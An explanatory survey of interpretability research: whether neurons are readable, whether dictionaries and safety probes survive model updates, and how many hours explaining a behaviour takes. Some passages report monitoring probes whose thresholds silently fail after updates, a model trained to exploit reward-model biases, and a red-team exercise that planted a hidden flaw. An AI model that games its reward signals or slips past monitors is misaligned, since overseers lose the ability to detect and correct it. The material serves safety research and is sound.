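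The 92.2% figure also leaves out the Qwen model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts the model selects for each token. Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When inneratom-ai counted it too, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18% under the original rule, or to 12% with all the neurons ranked together. Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because the model sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixtures of experts, sorting the tokens with a simple grouping algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. It is unknown whether this affects the Qwen model too.

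The main difficulty for the claim that readable neurons solve the problem is that a person might understand each of 286,000 neurons and still not know why the model chose a particular word, because the explanation lies in how the neurons work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related objection. It argues that interpretability should explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text prove little. It proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

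A single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons than are needed to keep every prediction nearly intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. The paper uses this sparsity to trace which neurons cause a given output, as an attribution graph does with features, but without training a transcoder first.

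*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests looking at what a neuron adds to the model's activation as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

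In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions and Jacobian lens readings, without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than probes trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. A team with no examples of a danger could therefore use neurons as a quick first detector and replace them with a probe later.

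A team that skips the dictionary saves the compute needed to train it but still has to label the model's neurons. Kimi K2 has about 47 million neurons in its experts, whereas the smallest set of dictionaries in the earlier estimate had 7 million features for the whole model. Even if neurons are as readable as features, a team that wants a complete catalogue will have several times as many parts to describe.

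### Models built to be readable

A developer could avoid the problem by training a model whose parts have clear meanings. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to do this with concepts that people choose in advance. The company labels its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserts a module between the model's last layer and its output. The module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts,

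$$h \approx k + u + \varepsilon$$

where $k$ comes from the labelled concepts, $u$ from further concepts that the model discovers in training, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The step after the module only multiplies and adds, so each part's contribution to the score of every possible next token can be calculated exactly.

Guide Labs trained families of such models across a 1,000-fold range of compute and measured four properties, including how accurately the module detects concepts and how much of each prediction passes through those concepts. All four improved with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts better and kept them more separate from the discovered ones, while more training text brought the concepts closer to their human meanings. The largest model, Steerling-8B, roughly matched the trend from smaller models on three measures and beat it on the fourth. By contrast,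 Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain in readability from size in ordinary models.

Guide Labs gives no figure for the extra training cost, so these estimates are rough. If most of the module's concepts are labelled, the module is small compared with the model's 8 billion weights. Labelling the training text could cost more than adding the module. If an AI model as large as the one being trained does the labelling, reading the text once takes a third as much compute as training on it. A smaller labeller would cost less, and a company could reuse the labels for later models.

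The gaps in what the design explains are more of a concern than its cost. The module comes after all the ordinary layers, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the model arrived at those concepts. If a model decided to deceive someone, the decision could take place in layers that are as opaque as any other model's. The labelled concepts also cover only what people thought of beforehand, although the discovered concepts may help fill in what they missed.

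OpenAI's approach changes the model more fundamentally and costs much more. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

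The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the text.

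These explanations can predict a model's mistakes, which most neuron descriptions have not been tested on. A second circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Even though the circuits were this small, a researcher needed about a day to interpret each one.

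But Gao and colleagues call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Training still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets back to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with 10 million non-zero weights has 10 billion in total, and training it takes about as much arithmetic per token as training an ordinary model with 10 billion. The researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer weights than the smallest GPT-2 has. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both this size limit and the extra compute as open problems. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

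Limiting how many neurons can be active may add less overhead than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire on any token. An AI judge used descriptions of the neurons to predict when they fire, and was right 87% of the time. For an ordinary model with the same prediction error, it was right 60% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary one. That overhead is much lower than OpenAI's, but the model has five layers and was trained only on simple stories, so this is weak evidence of what the overhead would be for a large model.

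Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, along with small translators, called bridges, that convert activations between the two at every layer. If the match is close enough, researchers can study the sparse model's simpler circuits instead. The results are preliminary, and a developer would have to pay to train a new sparse model for each ordinary model it wanted to explain.

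## What must be redone when a new model version appears

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its launch posts. A team that repeated all its interpretability work for every release would have had five months per model at Anthropic's pace and an average of 12 days at Google's.

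How much the team has to repeat depends on how the company made the new model. The company can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further from its current weights. It can pretrain again with the same design, starting from new random weights. Or it can change the design, for example by adding layers or making them wider. Findings carry over best after fine-tuning.

### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

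A direction in a model's activations can keep its meaning after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights. Most tests of this compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the chat model its developer made from it.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them. Replacing the chat model's activations with its own dictionary's reconstruction raised its prediction error from 1.70 to 1.78. Using the base model's dictionary instead raised it to 1.80, only slightly more. The swap also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual.

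These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large values, which occur mostly at the first token of a text. The swapped dictionary reconstructed these very badly. The team solved this by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The updated dictionary was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, so the update took 1/160 as much text. The team didn't check whether the updated dictionary's features were as easy to interpret.

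McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 the same way, by retraining the base model's dictionaries on replies the chat model had written to prompts from public datasets. This made training more stable and let researchers compare the base and chat dictionaries feature by feature. When two dictionaries are trained from scratch, the numbering of their features is arbitrary, so feature 5,000 in one has no connection to feature 5,000 in the other.

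The last layers may need more work than the rest. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, the base model's dictionary worked about as well on the chat version as one trained for that version, but at the deepest layer it did worse.

### Whether the labels still hold

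A dictionary can score well on prediction error and still miss features that matter for safety, because those features may have little effect on ordinary predictions. Lieberum and colleagues also found that base dictionaries barely increased a chat model's prediction error but reconstructed its activations less faithfully. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly old features activate, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base and chat dictionaries for a Gemma model gave similar prediction errors, but the chat dictionary reproduced the direction that controls refusal more accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (about 11° off) compared with 0.86 (about 31° off) for the base dictionary.

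Even a dictionary that still reconstructs well can have outdated labels. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied dictionaries trained on base models to six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Reconstruction was 7–9% worse, and most of the loss came from using chat text, not from the change of model. But on tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, only 10–50% of the dictionary features active in either model were active in both.

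To study refusal, the researchers picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and did the same for the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat model's direction cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to about 70%. A safety team that kept using the base model's list would have been monitoring mostly the wrong features in the chat model.

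Circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task, may be more stable under fine-tuning, with exceptions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a study by Prakash and colleagues (2024) of how a model tracks which entity has which attribute. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, only more strongly. But Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that how a model computes refusal depends on the fine-tuning method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Safety training deliberately changes behaviour such as refusal, so the circuits a safety team cares about may be among the least stable.

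### Reinforcement learning with a fixed dictionary

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights through 600 steps of this training on mathematics problems. They saved 13 versions, including the starting model, and trained one dictionary on activations from all of them. They then kept the dictionary fixed, so each feature corresponded to the same direction in every version.

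The changes were small and gradual, and most involved about ten features. They were four to five times as large near the output as in the early layers. The features that grew stronger mainly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers added these features' directions to the original model, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, close to the 17.5% reached after reinforcement learning. After an update like this, a team might learn most of what it needs by checking a few features.

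The study's dictionary was trained on activations from every version, so the study doesn't show that a team could have reused an old one. The dictionary also left more than half the variance unexplained, so it could have missed other changes. And 600 steps on a small model is very little training compared with what frontier companies do. When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, its reasoning improved modestly, along with its formatting. Tsatsos found even smaller changes in other models trained by reinforcement learning alone, whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. It is unknown how far this holds for the long reinforcement learning runs behind today's reasoning models.

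### Probes that rank correctly and still fail

A company might train a probe to detect harmful requests and keep using it after updating the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four properties on two models and twelve kinds of update, giving 2,520 cases across layers and training runs. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes related to refusal were the least fragile. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the information but represented it differently.

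Heavier training did much less damage in a study by Tsatsos, who trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning models by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from its larger model R1. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17–35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because a turn by an angle $\theta$ leaves a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation along the old direction, which is still 82% at 35°.

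It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Tsatsos tested one property, chose the layer that worked best, and averaged the activations over eight tokens. Duan tested four properties at six fixed layers, using only the last token. A team can't assume that its probe will still work on a new model, but it can test the probe in minutes if it has kept its labelled examples.

That test has to include the threshold. A probe gives each text a score, and the company flags texts that score above a threshold it chooses. AUROC depends only on how the texts rank, so it stays the same if an update raises every score equally, even though many more harmless texts then cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds for later public models. The table gives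 five of their 18 comparisons. The first two rows use a different set of prompts from the other three.

| Update | False alarms, new rate ÷ old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
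| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.0 | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

After the first update, the probe flagged about 15% of harmless prompts, and after the last, it caught half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC hardly changed in any row, so a company that tracked only AUROC would have missed both problems.

The repair is easy once someone knows it is needed. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and chose the threshold again, which restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons of their first experiment without any new labels. Duan repaired the ranking by running the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitting a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones. This fixed all 111 damaged cases Duan tried, although a probe only had to regain half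 its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count as fixed. The threshold still needs to be chosen again after the activations are converted. When Shire and Kim converted them with one standard method, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

### A new pretraining run

The probes in the Llama and Qwen rows probably still work because the later models began from the earlier ones' weights, so these rows are not good evidence that probes survive a new pretraining run. If two models start from different random weights, nothing makes position 100 of the activation mean the same thing in both, and the old probe should do little better than guessing. Outsiders can't tell from a version number whether a company started from the old weights or from new random ones, but an old probe that still works is good evidence that it started from the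 old weights.

Tsatsos quotes a similar observation from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Their detectors for hidden triggers worked on models that had different hidden goals but shared the same base model, and did not work on models with other base models.

Separate pretraining runs can still produce similar features in different positions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on smaller and larger models from the same family, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a formula that converts an activation $h_A$ in the small model into an activation in the large one:

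$$h_B \approx P h_A + q$$

They called this formula a stitch and used it to translate a dictionary from the small model to the large one. The translated dictionary was poor, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 9B. One reason is that the small model's activations contain fewer numbers, so the translated features can cover only part of the larger model's space. In an experiment on two Pythia models with only 70 and 160 million weights, further training brought the translated dictionary to a good level of accuracy with 30–50% less compute than training one from scratch, including the compute used to make the stitch.

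Reusing an old dictionary therefore saves at most about half the compute here, whereas after fine-tuning Mistral it saved more than 99% of the training text. Simpler tools transferred better. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained there. Steering directions for changing the language of a reply transferred between the Gemma models for some languages but not others.

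A circuit consists of particular neurons and attention heads, so it can't carry over exactly to a new model, but the method it implements might. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through pretraining and across model sizes, including one that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual components changed, sometimes substantially and late in training, but the overall method stayed the same. Circuits in larger models had more components. A researcher who has understood the circuit in one model would therefore know what to look for in the next, but would still have to find the components and test them.

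### A new architecture

When a new model has a different number of layers or wider activations, an old probe doesn't even fit. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long list $g(x)$ and measure the angle between that list and the list for each anchor $a_i$:

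$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers per text, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's 300 numbers can then run on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and they don't need labels.

In models with 3 to 12 billion weights, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance, but results varied widely. When predicting the right answer to multiple-choice questions, they kept 99% on one set of general knowledge questions but only 58% on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe trained on the target model worked well.

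A portable probe, one that still works on a new model version, mainly saves labelling and validation work, since training a new probe takes little compute. Labels that describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, stay correct for every future model, so the team can reuse them. Portable probes are most useful when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether an answer was wrong or deceptive, because the team would otherwise have to collect and judge new outputs.

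### Studying only the differences

A crosscoder takes another approach. It is one dictionary trained on two models at once, so a team can ask which features only one of them has. For activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ of the two models on the same text, a basic version computes

$$a = \max(0,\; E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A a + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B a + c_B$$

Both models share the list of feature strengths $a$, but model A's feature directions are in $D_A$ and model B's are in $D_B$. If a feature's direction in $D_A$ is close to zero, the feature belongs only to model B.

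Researchers first used crosscoders to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed features the base model already had and suppressed some others. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to models with different architectures, because new releases often change the architecture. It also modified the crosscoder to isolate features unique to one model more cleanly. Without researchers specifying what to look for, the modified method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

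Crosscoders save reading time but use more compute. If 5% of a million features are unique to the new model, the team can read 50,000 descriptions instead of a million. A crosscoder has two sets of directions, so it has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary dictionary with the same number of features, and a team needs a new one for every pair of models.

Examining only the differences between versions is safe to the extent that someone has understood the old model. No one has fully explained any commercial model, so a danger that was missed in the old version and remains in the new one would be missed again. A shared feature may also have taken on a new role, as happened with refusal in Gemma. Some apparent differences may not be real. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) deals with errors that come from forcing a crosscoder to use few features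 at a time.

### Spreading the cost over a version's months in service

Suppose a complete analysis of one version costs 100 units, and the team has to redo a share $s$ of it for the next version. If each version stays in service for $m$ months, the analysis costs

$$\frac{100\,s}{m}$$

units a month. The table uses the five months between the two Claude Fable models, Google's average of 0.4 months, and a pace in between.

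| Months in service | Everything redone | Half redone | 5% redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 125 | 12.5 |

A team that redoes 5% of its work for each new model version at Google's release pace spends less per month than one that redoes all of it at Anthropic's pace. The two would spend the same if the team at Google's pace redid 8%.

Retraining dictionaries after fine-tuning falls far below that limit. The Mistral update needed less than 1% of the original text. Retraining them after a new pretraining run is far above it, since stitching still requires 50–70% of the compute. But a company can't easily pretrain a new frontier model every 12 days. When several models come out within weeks, the company has probably fine-tuned some of them from a shared base, which is where reuse works best, or trained them in parallel.

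New pretraining is also less of a problem for compute than it appears from the table, because the developer has just used the compute for a whole new pretraining run. For Kimi K2, training the smallest full set of dictionaries from scratch after every pretraining run would add only about 0.07% to the run's compute.

The cost of redoing labels and explanations is harder to estimate. Given the results on feature drift, a team has to recheck any label it relies on, even after fine-tuning. None of the results above measure the share of labels it would have to replace. If that share were 30%, the monthly cost at Google's pace would be 75 units. Even a team that can cover this cost will fall behind if a single check takes longer than 12 days.

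### What accumulates

There is good evidence that interpretability methods and general findings last even when particular results no longer apply to a new model. McDougall and colleagues largely reused the training method of the first Gemma Scope on a new generation of models. Collections of labelled text, stored harmless prompts and anchors also remain useful. Induction heads appeared in model after model, and the method for completing "Mary and John" sentences recurred across model sizes. Reusing these methods, materials and findings makes each new analysis less work than the last, a reduction that a count of expired dictionaries does not measure.

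General findings describe what models usually do, but a safety team often needs to know about exceptions. Knowing how refusal works in five earlier models gives a team a good first guess about the sixth. A new fine-tuning method may still have produced a different mechanism, as Nguyen and colleagues found some methods do. The team therefore has to test the guess on the weights the company plans to release, though accumulated knowledge can shorten that work.

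Reusing a tool also preserves its flaws. The probes that Tsatsos transferred between models kept their accuracy, but they also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts in one test set, which its makers had chosen because they sound harmful. The probes had partly learned to recognise alarming language. A company that checked only whether such a probe kept its accuracy after each update would keep a mediocre detector for years.

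## Human hours needed to explain one behaviour

Whenever a new model version appears, someone has to recheck the old explanations and perhaps write new ones. Researchers have published few figures for how long this takes. By the best available figures, explaining a model's behaviour on a short prompt takes a few hours once the tools for that model exist, and only about a quarter of attempts succeed.

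### One explanation from start to finish

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence. They began by choosing the behaviour. When a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should add "Mary". The answer is easy to score because it is a single token, and software can produce many variations from a few templates. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

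The team then looked for the parts of the model involved. Each attention step has several attention heads, which move information between tokens independently. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in total. The researchers patched one head at a time, replacing its output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, and measured how much the gap between the two names' scores changed. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

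To name a head, the team checked which tokens it reads from and designed an experiment to test what it does with them. Three heads near the output, which the team called name movers, read from names. When the team fed a name to one of these heads, the head's top five predictions included that name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and others detect the repetition. The team therefore hypothesised that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

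Switching off all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the score gap by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then had 26 heads in seven groups. When the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, 87% of the gap remained.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team removed random heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 87% of the original gap, so the explanation was incomplete. The researchers also left the feed-forward steps unexplained and skipped some checks for lack of time.

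The team used its explanation to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, although the team concedes that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent. Software can patch every head automatically, but a person has to guess what each head does and devise a way to test the guess. Lindsey and colleagues expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and point out that guessing takes more work when each guess is harder to test. If each test takes a day, a researcher who needs five guesses spends a working week.

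Researchers also tend to choose behaviours that are easy to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same name task, partly because success is easy to score and there is earlier work to compare with. That work is now so familiar that GPT-5 can describe the circuit's main parts when asked, as a reply printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. The time needed to rediscover this circuit is therefore a poor guide to how long a new behaviour would take to explain.

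### A partial explanation of Chinchilla

Eight months after the GPT-2 study, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The full model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion weights did so 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

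The team succeeded in finding the components involved. A model's final scores are close to the sum of its components' contributions, so the team could measure every component's direct contribution at once instead of patching them one by one. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward steps) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Copying their activations from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's accuracy.

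Working out what those components do was harder. The most interesting heads find the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The researchers guessed that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the questions. Changing the punctuation had little effect. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the heads must also depend on the usual letters.

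The explanation mainly covers the last part of the circuit. The team did some preliminary work on the earlier parts but did not study how Chinchilla identifies the right answer. They call the manual work "very labor intensive" but don't say how many hours it took.

### Attribution graphs: a few hours per prompt

Attribution graphs require much of the work up front. A team trains a transcoder once for each model, and software can then draw a graph for any prompt. Outsiders can draw these graphs for popular open models with the library Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

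In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), software first removes the parts of the graph with little influence on the output. A researcher then reads texts that activate each remaining feature and labels it, groups features that play the same role on this prompt, and traces the paths between groups. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They describe grouping by hand as labour-intensive.

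The last step is to test the explanation on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

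According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Testing can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. These estimates are impressions from people who built the method, not results of timed trials, and a newcomer would probably be slower.

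| Task | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the key mechanisms in a graph | Under 10 minutes | Published |
| Get the overall picture | 1–2 hours | Published |
| Understand the circuits on a prompt of tens of words | "A few hours" | Published |
| Interpret one circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models | About a day | Published |
| Get one satisfying account, counting failed attempts | 4–8 hours, before testing | Estimate |
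| Explain the GPT-2 or Chinchilla behaviour | Unknown | No published figure |

The estimate of four to eight hours is based on the finding that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight. It is probably too high because it assumes that failures take as long as successes, and a researcher can give up on some graphs within minutes.

Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, which appears in the graphs as error nodes that nobody can interpret. When the team garbled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

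The graphs also don't explain why attention heads read from the tokens they do. Haiku answered B, the letter for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows a feature that marks B as correct, but not how the model determined this. The older methods did better because they partly explained how Chinchilla's heads find the right letter. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs also miss the induction mechanism, which earlier methods could explain.

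The faster method also produces a narrower explanation, because each graph covers one prompt while the GPT-2 circuit applies to a whole class of sentences. In a review of circuit tracing written jointly by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds any two numbers. A general explanation usually requires many related prompts, so it takes more hours than a single graph.

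### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these cases the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but a safety team may have to find the problem first. In a 2025 exercise that Amodei describes, a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

The exercise is good evidence that people can find a planted flaw and that the tools can help. It is weaker evidence that the tools save time, because Amodei doesn't say how long the teams took or compare teams that examined the model's internals with teams that didn't. The blue teams could also learn from the red team whether they had found the flaw, whereas a team studying an ordinary model has nobody to tell it when to stop looking.

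Finding a hidden goal also doesn't fully explain the behaviour it causes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to get high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One of these biases was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

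Features for the reward models' biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But ordinary recipe features contributed more strongly, which suggests that training had given the model a separate habit of mentioning chocolate. An auditor who examined only the bias features would have missed this habit.

In the joint review of circuit tracing, Nanda and Lindsey propose, as future work, using such exercises to measure the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and confirming the correct explanation. Researchers could then compare tools by how many hours they save.

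### The attention budget

Explaining behaviours one at a time takes far less reading than studying a whole dictionary. Suppose someone spent one minute on each feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet:

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000\ \text{minutes}}{60} \approx 570{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

If one person spent a minute on each feature and worked 2,000 hours a year, covering one layer of one model would take about 280 years. Skipping the 65% of features that were dead would reduce this to about 100 years. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would take over 8,000 years at the same rate.

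But only a tiny share of features is active on any one token. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million features, an average of 235 were active on each token. A prompt of 30 tokens would therefore have about 7,000 active features, which would take 118 hours to read. Many of these features are repeats, because the same feature is often active on several neighbouring tokens.

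Pruning reduces the reading further. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove 90% of a graph's nodes while losing only about 20% of the explained behaviour, which would cut the 118 hours to 12. A node is usually one feature on one token. The table shows how much reading remained for one short prompt, in which a small 18-layer model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The reading times are estimates at one minute per node.

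| Nodes kept | Completeness | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 27 minutes |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 | 55 minutes |
| 137 | 0.83 | 2.3 hours |
| 236 | 0.87 | 3.9 hours |

The default setting takes about an hour, in line with the published figure of one to two hours for an overall picture. Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as much reading.

One minute may be too little time to label a feature reliably. Even with addition, where the right answer is never in doubt, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on example texts alone. They mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They expect worse confusion with vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal. But labels can be reused, and a team that draws many graphs for the same model will encounter features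 it has already labelled.

Explaining a behaviour across many prompts requires reading more features than explaining it on a single prompt, but far fewer than the full dictionary contains. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent across all two-digit additions. Reading them at one minute each would take 49 hours, a little over a working week.

Reading only active features is enough to explain why a model did something, unless the cause is a feature that something else has switched off. Claude declines to answer questions by default, and features for familiar names suppress that default. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", which roughly doubles the reading.

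The shortcut is much less useful for showing that a model will never do something, because the relevant features may not be active on any prompt the team has tried. Working through every circuit instead of every feature would still take too long. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and one million at two hours each would take 1,000 working years.

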